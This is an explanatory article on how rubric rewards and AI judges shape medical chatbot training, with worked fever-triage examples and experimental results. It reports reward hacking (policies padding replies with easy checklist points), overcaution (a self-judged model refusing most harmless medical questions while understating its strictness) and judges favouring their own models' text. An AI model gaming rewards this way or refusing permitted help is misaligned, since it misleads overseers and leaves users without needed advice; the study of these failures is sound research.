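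The imbalance is understandable, because someone writing a rubric for the fever question will quickly think of fluids, thermometers and warning signs but can't list every way a reply might mislead the parent, distract her or sound too certain.

During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for including something, but slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% for avoiding something. The policy improved most on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These are probably among the easiest criteria to learn to meet, since advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

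HealthBench gives more weight (22.5%) to avoiding faults, which may explain why the panel found less damage there. But this is a correlation from a single training run. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on a more balanced rubric, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline.

### A steeper fall on physicians' criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger decline and tested several explanations for it. The researchers trained models with four and eight billion parameters on medical questions. Each rubric had roughly 20 to 30 criteria, and the reward was the usual weighted sum. They repeated the main experiments three times.

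Two scores measure the results. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and the training did not use. A reply meets these criteria if it gets the main decision right for the particular user, for instance by stating an emergency referral clearly.

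For the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage would have reported an improvement. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline in appropriateness came early. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and saved the model every 50 steps, appropriateness had dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50. Early stopping would have helped against Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, but here training would have had to stop almost immediately.

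One conversation in the test closely resembles the example of the feverish baby. The user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. A reply fails one of them if its emergency referral is so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care. To meet the other, it must either ask for the information needed to tell whether this is an emergency or give advice for each likely situation.

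A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both coverage and appropriateness, so no physician assessed the trained policies' replies. On HealthBench's validation data, its macro F1 with physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician and 0.71 for GPT-4.1. Two other judges also found that appropriateness fell, but they disagreed about how far:

| Judge | Untrained model | Trained policy |
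|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| Doubao-lite, related to the training judge | 78.0 | 69.8 |

The direction of the change is therefore better established than its size. Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge, showed only a small fall, so a developer who used it to check the policy would have missed most of the problem. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared replies without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94%, respectively, of the pairs where they reached a stable preference.

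### Adding up the fever checklist

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to rewards that add up points, because a reply can then make up for missing the most important item by collecting several easy ones.

Suppose the parent of the seven-week-old had sent only those five words. An illustrative rubric gives 5 points for urgent referral (telling her to call 111 now if the baby is under three months), 3 for asking the baby's age and 2 for listing warning signs. It also gives 2 points each for advice on hydration, thermometer use, medicine doses and follow-up, so the maximum score is 18. Reply A does only the first three things, while Reply B does everything except the urgent referral.

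The rubric can also group the first three criteria as triage and the other four as home care. A reply then earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group.

| | Ordinary sum | Two all-or-nothing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A: referral, age and warning signs | 10/18 = 0.56 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| Reply B: everything except the referral | 13/18 = 0.72 | 8/18 = 0.44 |

The judge marked every item correctly in both columns. If these were the only two replies in the group, GRPO would give B an advantage of +1 and A an advantage of −1 under the ordinary sum, and the reverse with grouping. Grouping removes the 5 points B earned for asking about age and listing warning signs, because those items count only if the reply also includes the referral.

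Grouping also changes which improvements are worth learning. Under the sum, asking the baby's age always adds 3/18, or 0.17. With groups, the expected gain depends on the rest of the group:

expected gain = (weight of the group / total weight) × probability that the reply meets the group's other criteria

If the policy includes the referral half the time and the warning signs 40% of the time, and the two are independent, learning to ask the baby's age adds 10/18 × 0.2, or 0.11, to its expected score. If it includes each of them 90% of the time, learning to ask adds 0.45. The policy therefore gains most from adding the missing item to a triage assessment that is nearly complete.

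The result still depends on the weights. Adding two more home-care criteria worth 2 points each would put B ahead again, 0.55 to 0.45. All-or-nothing groups can also be too harsh. A reply that asks the baby's age, sends the parent to 111 and covers home care but forgets the warning signs would score 0.44, the same as B, although it is much safer.

### Testing the explanations

The researchers first checked whether the reward favoured easy points by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, no more than the change from rewording an answer, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all. A policy could therefore raise its reward by dropping the main advice and mentioning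 one more checklist item.

This test doesn't fully separate the effects of a bad rubric from those of a lenient judge. Some criteria may require only a mention, in which case the judge was right to give the points, while others may require an explanation that the judge failed to look for. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison separates the two better because the same advanced models judged with and without the rubric.

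The researchers then retrained the smaller model, making one change at a time. The table shows the main results, including the average reply length in characters.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Ordinary sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Ordinary sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
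| Ordinary sum, moderate KL penalty (0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Ordinary sum, strong KL penalty (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Length seems to explain little of the loss in appropriateness, although the trained policy wrote about four times as much as the untrained model. Halving the length limit made replies 42% shorter but recovered only about one point of appropriateness, evidently because the shorter replies had the same faults.

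Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests. The change was fairly mild, because only 13.5% of the criteria counted as critical and only 2.6% concerned needless tests. In the fever example, tripling the referral to 15 points would put A ahead, by 20/28 to 13/28. But a rubric with 30 criteria has many more easy points to outweigh, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a much heavier weight would work.

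The KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning, and at that strength coverage rose by less than two points.

Combining the same criteria differently worked better. Scoring the criteria in all-or-nothing groups recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score recovered slightly more, which agrees with the earlier finding in *Rubrics as Rewards* that an overall score worked better than a sum. Both changes also improved coverage. Since the questions, criteria and training algorithm stayed the same, these results are good evidence that summing the criteria caused part of the loss.

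A different experiment shows that the training questions did not cause the worse answers. The researchers fine-tuned the untrained model on example answers from RubricHub, the collection that had supplied the medical questions and rubrics. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's score, and HealthBench coverage was about the same as with the best reinforcement learning method. Each example answer had the highest rubric score of six candidates, so rubrics can be useful for choosing answers to imitate even when training directly on their scores makes answers worse. However, this fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on a medical exam from 65.2% to 59.5%.

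### ProRubric

The researchers' proposed remedy, ProRubric, also groups the criteria but rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Before training starts, a language model sorts the checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer fail that group whatever else it contains. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

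In the published example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria, and ProRubric turns them into four groups:

| Group | Weight | The answer fails if, for example, it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | mentions only harmless explanations |
| Expected tests | 36 | leaves out CT scans of both areas |
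| Clear communication | 20 | uses jargon without explaining it |

The example also shows two weaknesses. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency can still earn 174 of the 233 points (75%), because each group's weight is the sum of the points for its old criteria, and the possible causes had the most points. The emergency group also fails if the answer leaves out advice about not eating or drinking, so a reply that sends the patient straight to hospital without this advice would get no more credit for the group than one that tells the patient to rest at home.

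ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8, compared with 26.0 for the ordinary sum, and coverage to 35.0. On "My baby has a fever", its policy wrote about half as much and met both of the physicians' criteria. For the larger model, appropriateness was 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the ordinary sum. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered the smaller model's score by 2.3 points, so most of the benefit came from grouping. The overall score in the table above did about as well as ProRubric in medicine and required no rewriting.

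These policies remained well below the untrained models, at 54.1 and 62.5. ProRubric's replies still averaged 9,800 characters. When replies were compared without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's over the untrained model's in two-thirds of the pairs it could decide, but GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written ProRubric's groups, which might have favoured the method, although using groups written by another model changed appropriateness by less than two points.

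A developer might get a better balance by combining ProRubric with the moderate KL penalty. This version scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, with replies of about 4,900 characters. It kept almost half of ProRubric's gain in coverage, and its appropriateness score was only 6 points lower than the untrained model's, compared with a drop of 28 points for the ordinary sum.

Training with an ordinary sum does not always cause this damage. On a separate test that used the same four general criteria in every subject, training lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. ProRubric did slightly worse than the ordinary sum on questions that called for a broad survey of research, where the answer is meant to cover many points.

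### Missing criteria or the wrong sum

The two papers explain the same reversal differently. Mahmoud and colleagues think rubrics include too little about what to avoid, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the problem lies largely in adding up the criteria. A developer who accepts the first explanation would write more criteria, while one who accepts the second would keep the criteria and change how the score is calculated.

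The evidence that summing the scores contributes to the loss is stronger, because the researchers changed the sum and kept the criteria fixed. But the best of these changes recovered less than 40% of the loss. The paper attributes the rest to ProRubric still adding up its groups, which lets a policy make up for failing one by passing another. One of the paper's experiments fits poorly with this explanation. When the researchers put the whole checklist into a single group, there were no groups left to add up, yet appropriateness was 36.9, the same as with several groups.

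Missing criteria probably explain much of the remaining loss. In another experiment, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric: the reply should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. It also raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, and from 36.7 to 44.1 with the checklist that the judge marks with one overall score. Coverage didn't fall with the ordinary sum or with ProRubric.

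The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method, because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria in the test. They also gave it as much weight as an average ProRubric group, equal to between a fifth and a half of the original checklist. The training judge applied it badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed the criterion and found about half of the failures unjustified. Even so, the result suggests that both papers are partly right, and that developers should check what a rubric leaves out as well as how it combines the points.

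### Other ways of combining criteria

A developer can also make the reward conditional on essential criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a reply gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. If urgent referral were the only essential criterion in the fever example, reply B would score 0 and reply A would keep its 0.56. This rule also treats the reply that omits only the warning signs more sensibly than grouping does, scoring it 0.89 instead of 0.44. But if the judge wrongly failed an excellent reply on the referral, that reply would get no reward. The model would also learn nothing under GRPO from a question on which every reply left out the referral.

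Some criteria make sense only if the reply has already met another. Advice on what to tell the 111 adviser is of little use to a parent if the reply never suggests calling 111. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents these dependencies as a graph for each question and uses it to adjust the credit for each criterion before adding up the points.

A rubric's weights may also differ from those that training actually uses. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can correctly separate replies that meet a criterion from those that don't, but by a wider margin for some criteria than for others. Suppose a judge scores hydration advice 0.9 when present and 0.1 when absent, but scores referral 0.6 and 0.4. If the two criteria have equal weights, learning to mention hydration would raise the reward four times as much as learning to refer the parent.

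Most rubrics also score missing advice the same as wrong advice. If a criterion awards points for correct advice on paracetamol, a reply that doesn't mention it and a reply that recommends it for a seven-week-old both get zero. In *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the judge gives +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, so a policy risks losing points when it adds uncertain claims.

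With the same rubrics, this change raised the average score on six medical tests from 49.3 to 51.5, and the score on HealthBench's hard questions from 32.7 to 36.4. Zhu and colleagues also report that yes-or-no scoring produced higher training rewards but lower test results, which they see as a sign of reward hacking. However, the rewards are not directly comparable, because deducting points for errors lowers the reward even if the answers stay the same. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, and five of the six tests measure medical knowledge more than communication.

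Even when errors are penalised, a policy can offset them by getting other points right. Zhu and colleagues show that an answer with two correct points and one wrong one gets the same average score, 1/3, as an answer with one correct point and two omissions. The wrong point in an answer to the parent could be the dose of a medicine.

### Penalties for length

Long replies are the most visible symptom of these problems, but rubric training doesn't always produce them. In the Health-SCORE experiments, Yang and colleagues found that answers averaged 364 tokens after training, compared with 683 for the original model. Training on physicians' own rubrics also shortened them, to 425. The researchers warn that shorter answers don't rule out other shortcuts.

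*Baichuan-M2* (2025), which describes a 32-billion-parameter medical model, reports the more familiar problem that rubric training led the model to try to "cover everything", which gave users more to read. Its developers added a bonus for short answers, equal to 4 divided by the square root of the length in tokens. A 400-token answer gets 0.2 and a 1,600-token answer gets 0.1, on top of a rubric score between 0 and 1. The bonus applies only when the policy's answers to a question already score well, and the lowest-scoring ones don't receive it. Without these conditions, a policy could get the bonus by writing very little.

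The answers became shorter while the model's HealthBench score continued to rise. Medical experts compared the finished model with GPT-OSS-120B on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. They preferred the finished model's communication in 67% of evaluations because it was easier to read, better structured and more concise. This is encouraging, particularly because people made the judgements. But the developers ran the comparison, and because they used another company's model as the comparator, the result doesn't show how much the rubric training or the length bonus contributed.

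Test designers have also started to correct for length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that evaluations of leading models on HealthBench now penalise longer answers, and cites HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 benchmark of real clinician chats. This penalty makes it harder to gain points by adding material, which should give developers less reason to train models to do so.

A length penalty is only a partial remedy. All the rubric-trained policies in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* already lost reward for replies of more than 4,096 tokens, and appropriateness still collapsed. The penalty also doesn't distinguish the sentences the parent needs from the rest. It falls whether the policy cuts the advice about thermometers or the instruction to call 111.

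## How a judge's preferences can reinforce themselves

In the experiments with weak judges and faulty checklists, the policy changed while the judge or checklist stayed the same. Developers often update the judge as well. They may train a new reward model on the policy's latest replies, or use the improved policy as the judge for the next round. If the first judge has a slight bias, later judges can then learn to score replies that fit that bias as better.

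### Going round the loop

Suppose a judge slightly favours replies that open with reassurance, such as telling the parent of the feverish baby that fever is very common. These replies score a little higher, so training makes them more common. The developer then collects new replies from the updated policy and has the judge choose the better one in each pair. When only one reply opens with reassurance, the judge usually chooses it, and a new reward model trained on these choices learns to reward reassurance too. The next policy opens with reassurance even more often. After several rounds, a reply that begins "Call 111 now" is so unlike the others that a judge trained on them may mark it down as abrupt.

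Small effects compound quickly. Suppose 10% of replies have the trait at the start, and each round multiplies its odds (the share of replies with the trait divided by the share without it) by 1.5. The trait would then appear in 46% of replies after five rounds and 87% after ten. These numbers are illustrative, and a real multiplier would change from round to round.

Under GRPO, a trait the judge prefers stops giving replies an advantage once every sampled reply to a question has it, but by then the trait has already spread. A KL penalty would slow the spread. A criterion that deducts points when reassurance delays the referral could reverse it, as could new ratings from clinicians or parents, whose standards don't come from the policy's latest output.

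*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a version of this loop for general chatbots. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on a starting set of examples. This model produced the preference data for training a second model, and the second did the same for a third. The same model served as both policy and judge, so both changed in every round.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. If a KL penalty of weight β keeps the new model close to the previous one, the policy that maximises this reward follows a simple rule for any two answers:

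new odds = (old odds)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round squares the odds. If a model choosing between two answers starts with a 60% probability of sending the parent to 111, that probability rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If it starts at 40%, it falls to 31%, 16% and 4%. The loop raises the probability of whichever answer the model was already more likely to give, which helps when that answer is usually right.

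The evidence covers separate parts of the loop:

| Part of the loop | General models | Health models |
|---|---|---|
| A judge favours text from its own or a related model | Measured | Measured for a model's own text, without clinicians' ratings for comparison |
| Training spreads a judge's doubts about a whole category of questions | Measured | Only argued |
| Different judges make the same errors | Measured | Limited evidence |
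| Repeated rounds strengthen a tendency the model already had | Mixed results | Measured for refusals in one project |
| A gap in medical knowledge grows from round to round | – | Only argued |

### Results of repeated rounds

Repeated training on its own output often improves a model, but outside information can improve it further. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), three rounds of training without correct answers raised a small model's accuracy on logic puzzles from 31.0% to 44.1%. A single round with correct answers reached 46.6%, and adding such a round after the self-training raised accuracy to about 53%.

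The judge doesn't necessarily improve along with the answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trained a general model both to answer questions and to judge answers. The average score for its answers rose from 7.99 after the first round to 8.34 after the third, then fell to 8.29. The correlation between its rankings and a set of reference rankings rose from 0.21 to 0.38 in the second round, but fell to 0.33 in the third, while the answers were still improving.

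*Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (Nghiem, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test in health. The researchers trained four small models to answer harmless medical questions and refuse harmful ones, such as how to falsify patient records. Each model judged its own responses as accepting, cautious or refusing, and the researchers used these verdicts as training data for the next of five cycles. GPT-4o-mini assessed the results separately. Its verdicts had agreed well with the researchers' own on 200 responses (0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa).

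All four models became safer by this measure, mostly in the early cycles. The smallest, Llama-3B, improved steadily without refusing many more harmless questions, and its judgements of its own answers stayed close to GPT-4o-mini's. Llama-8B refused too many harmless questions from the start, and did so more often in later cycles.

Meditron-8B, the only model with extra medical training, changed the most. After one cycle, its safety score rose from 0.57 to 0.81, but the share of harmless questions that it refused or answered with unnecessary caution rose from 17% to 79%. About three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored about 0.75. As training continued, Meditron's own verdicts understated how strict it had become. If a developer had relied on those verdicts, the chatbot might have appeared to work well while refusing to answer the parent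 of the feverish baby.

Using Llama-3B as an outside judge partly corrected Meditron's excessive refusals. But Llama-3B counted more refusals than GPT-4o-mini did, and a version fine-tuned on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts counted fewer, so the outside judge had its own biases. The experiment, which used synthetic prompts, shows that a model's initial tendencies can shape several cycles of training, but not that a bias in communication style would grow in the same way.

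Repeated practice with simulated patients has also had good results. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes how AMIE learned diagnostic conversation by playing both doctor and patient, and reports that such training can produce systems that diagnose more accurately than primary care physicians. In another system, EvoPatient, the simulated patients become more complex as the doctor model improves, which may keep the training from becoming routine. These results don't isolate the effect of repeated rounds, and the survey treats the transfer of skills from simulation to real clinics as a critical challenge.

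### Favouring familiar text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or by related models. An early sign came from G-Eval, which uses GPT-4 to score text against written criteria. Genovese and colleagues describe how it scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones, even when human raters preferred the latter. This raised concerns about reward loops years before researchers examined the problem in medicine.

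It is difficult to measure because a model may rank its own answer first simply because the answer is best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked, then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

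rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other models rank it fifth on average, the bias is three places. The bias averaged 1.22 places and was positive for all eight judges. The table shows five of them, with a similar comparison of their scores on a 0 to 5 scale.

| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Difference in score |
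|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Terra ranked its own answers more than two places higher than the other judges did. A check of its scores alone would have suggested that it was hard on itself, because it was a harsh judge generally and scored its own answers lower than the others did. Removing the scoring criteria left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding the names is not an effective safeguard. In simulated consultations, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

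Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so their results show that judges disagree in a predictable direction but not which judge was right. The bias could come from a preference for familiar style or from shared beliefs. A model trained into the error that a feverish seven-week-old does not need urgent care will give that advice and also approve of it when judging.

Familiarity may explain at least part of the pattern in general models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare answers, and no judge saw text it had written. Judges still supported answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more than judges from other families did. Adjusting for human verdicts did not reduce this effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as other text, and adjusting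 for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. This reduction doesn't prove that familiarity was the cause.

Two safety tests found little self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, found no strong sign that its judges were more lenient towards models from their own family. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted known errors, such as a tenfold overdose, into records of AI agents working with patients' files. Judges seemed to favour agents from their own family, but the difference disappeared after accounting for the type of error. Self-preference may be weaker when a judge checks for a definite fault, although Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which it persisted even with objective yes-or-no criteria.

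Self-preference affects training less directly than it affects comparisons between companies' models. If the judge gave all of one policy's replies the same bonus, the bonus would cancel out under GRPO. But a judge that prefers predictable text would favour the replies most typical of its own writing, and training could then pull the policy towards the judge's style. Self-preference also matters when developers compare a model's output with human writing, as Palepu and colleagues did when they had Gemini choose between generated and human treatment plans.

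### Judges related to the model they train

A policy can also pick up a judge's preferences from its training examples. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 general prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another.

To measure the bias between two judges, they compared the win rate each judge gave its own student with the average win rate that student received from both judges. If GPT-4o's student won 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and 40% of those judged by Gemini, the average would be 50%, and GPT-4o's figure would be 20% above it. The leakage score averages this excess over the two students. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that had written the training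 examples:

| Relationship between judge and author of the examples | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and it also depended on the training method. Imitating a model's answers gave the score of 23.6%, while training with DPO on a model's choices gave 5.2%. The DPO figure is more relevant to RLAIF, but many health developers use both methods, fine-tuning on generated examples before reinforcement learning.

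The judges could not reliably recognise their students' writing, but a small program trained to tell the three students apart identified the writer of an answer 82% of the time. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of the bias therefore came from presentation, which a judge can reward without recognising any connection to itself.

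Health projects often use related models for different tasks. In the discharge-note project of Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini supplied the training examples, the simulated patient and the later ratings. Nobody has measured preference leakage in that project. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the clearest warning from medicine: a judge model related to the training judge detected only a small part of the fall in appropriateness that two other judges detected. That comparison included only one related judge, so other differences between the models could explain the result.

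### When judge and policy have the same gap

A judge can be wrong even if it has no preference for familiar text. Much of the written advice on childhood fever concerns older children, so a policy might learn that a feverish child who is feeding well can usually stay at home. A judge that learned from similar text might not penalise the same advice for a seven-week-old. The MedJUDGE review (Li and colleagues) calls this shared ignorance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a larger review (also Li and colleagues), makes the same argument about GPT judges that assess text by GPT models.

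Agreement between the two models can't reveal such an error. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 replies, 950 concern common conditions and 50 concern a rare disease. A judge is right about 912 of the first group but only 10 of the second. Its overall accuracy is 92.2%, which looks good. A related judge with the same gap would give the same verdict on all 50 replies about the rare disease, and the developer might be reassured by this agreement even though both judges were wrong about 40 of them.

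The MedJUDGE review argues that the people most exposed are patients with rare diseases, patients from under-represented groups and patients outside Western health systems, because the training data comes disproportionately from English-language records at Western academic hospitals. These patients also make up a small part of most test sets, so errors about them hardly affect the average score. The review also argues that reinforcement learning makes these gaps look like validated knowledge, because the policy keeps getting rewarded for them. The review doesn't measure this effect, and none of the 49 studies it covers checked a judge against a structurally different one trained on separate data.

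Experiments with general models suggest that some errors spread more easily than others. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) did 814 training runs in which small models answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". A model received a reward of 1 if the judge accepted its answer, 0 if the judge rejected it, and 0.5 if it didn't answer.

A judge's wrong verdicts about single answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. Judges approved their own policies' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. A judge's tendency to reject answers across a whole category, however, carried over widely. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B then refused to answer 98% of the new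 questions of this kind that it had previously got right. When prevented from saying "I don't know", it answered 94% of them correctly, so it had learned to withhold the answers without forgetting them.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, copying another judge's rejections. Llama refused 31% of the former-capital questions it could answer when none of the 12 was rejected, and 85% when four were. Its accuracy and overall refusal rate did not reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges caused almost the same damage, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

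These results partly support the argument about shared ignorance. If they apply to medicine, approving one false claim about a rare disease would probably not cause errors about other diseases. But a safety judge that rejected most replies about very young babies could teach a chatbot to turn away their parents, even if the chatbot could give the right advice. Nobody has run this experiment with a health chatbot.

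Self-generated rewards caused less of the problem. When Yue and Vance rewarded a model for giving the most common answer among 32 samples from its untrained version, it did about as well on new questions as a model trained with the correct answers, and kept about nine in ten of the capitals. The samples were drawn before training, so later changes to the model could not affect which answers were rewarded.

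Clinicians are a more independent but imperfect check. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a model trained on medical text may absorb the mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians, such as fixing on a first impression. It adds that a model and a clinician prone to the same type of error may not make it in the same cases, so the overlap has to be measured case by case.

### What a vote of three judges can correct

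Developers sometimes use several judges and take the majority verdict. If three judges are each wrong 15% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 0.061

The error rate falls from 15% to 6.1%. (The MedJUDGE review, the source of this example, prints 5.7%, which leaves out the case where all three are wrong.) If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the review uses this formula:

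0.061 + 0.6 × (0.15 − 0.061) = 0.114

The majority is then wrong 11.4% of the time, so three judges remove only about a quarter of the errors that one would make. The formula is exact if the judges share a single verdict in 60% of cases and decide independently in the rest. Under that assumption, it is also possible to work out what happens when a developer trusts only unanimous verdicts:

| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.6 |
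|---|---|---|
| Majority is wrong | 6.1% | 11.4% |
| All three are wrong | 0.3% | 9.1% |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.5% | 10.8% |

Unanimity is excellent evidence in the first column and only moderately good evidence in the second.

The review assumes the figure of 0.6 for judges from one family, based on a finding that models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) defines that 60% as how often two models choose the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question both have failed. It doesn't measure how often both fail, which is what matters for a vote.

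Direct measurements are now available for general tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open models. They converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

equivalent number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

The ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. This figure measures the information in the average of their verdicts and doesn't predict how accurate a vote would be. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The review's assumption for one model family was therefore close to what Hossain and colleagues measured across three companies. On a set of safety comparisons, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority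 was right 68% of the time, slightly below the individual judges' average of 71%.

There is less evidence in health. In Ghafouri's test of clinical agents, six judges combined detected errors only slightly better than the best judge alone. Correlated errors among the judges could explain the small gain, but so could the addition of weaker judges to a strong one.

Judges can share errors for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge made many of the same mistakes. The cause could be shared training, a tendency to read criteria too literally, a tendency to avoid top marks, or unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. A developer could address the unwritten conventions by adding them to the rubric, but a clearer rubric would not help judges that lack the medical knowledge.

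## How to validate a judge before and during training

A judge that gives rewards needs stricter checks than one that only reports results. Wang and colleagues describe a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + random error

During training, the policy can raise its reward by producing more of what the judge is biased towards instead of writing better replies. Developers therefore need evidence that the judge correctly ranks several replies to the same question, and still does so after training has changed them.

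Li and colleagues proposed the MedJUDGE framework after finding that few healthcare studies had tested their judges. The framework also applies to training, because they count any component that scores, filters or ranks clinical content, including a reward signal, as a judge.

### What the judge should measure

Before collecting ratings, a developer has to write down what a good reply achieves and who decides whether a reply achieves it. In the feverish baby example, physicians can say whether the reply sends the parent to 111 soon enough, and parents can say whether it is clear. A single rating for "good communication" would combine the two, so the developer couldn't tell which one the judge had got wrong.

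The judge also needs the patient details that determine whether a reply is right. Advice to watch and wait may be safe for a three-year-old but dangerous for a seven-week-old, so a judge can't assess it from the parent's last message alone if that message doesn't give the child's age. None of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review checked whether judges had such details or used them.

Developers should validate the judge in the format that will produce the reward. Pakull and colleagues had judges score single texts, choose between two texts or look for errors. Judges that came close to the experts in one format often fell short in another. Each format used different documents, which may explain some of the difference.

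### Agreement between experts, then with the judge

Experts should rate the same replies independently before anyone compares their ratings with the judge's, because the experts' agreement with each other shows how much agreement is possible. Li and colleagues recommend adding experts until each new one changes the agreement figure by less than 0.05. Larger panels meet this rule more easily, regardless of who is on them, because each new expert accounts for a smaller share of the pairs compared. Ten physicians from one hospital could therefore meet it and still share that hospital's habits. If experts keep disagreeing about a criterion, Li and colleagues would report the uncertainty rather than force a consensus. A developer could also leave that criterion out of the reward.

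The next step is to break down the judge's agreement with experts by topic. The evaluation judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* was close to the average physician overall, and matched physicians' macro F1 of 0.65 on emergency referrals. On how much detail a reply should give, it scored only 0.45, against physicians' 0.57.

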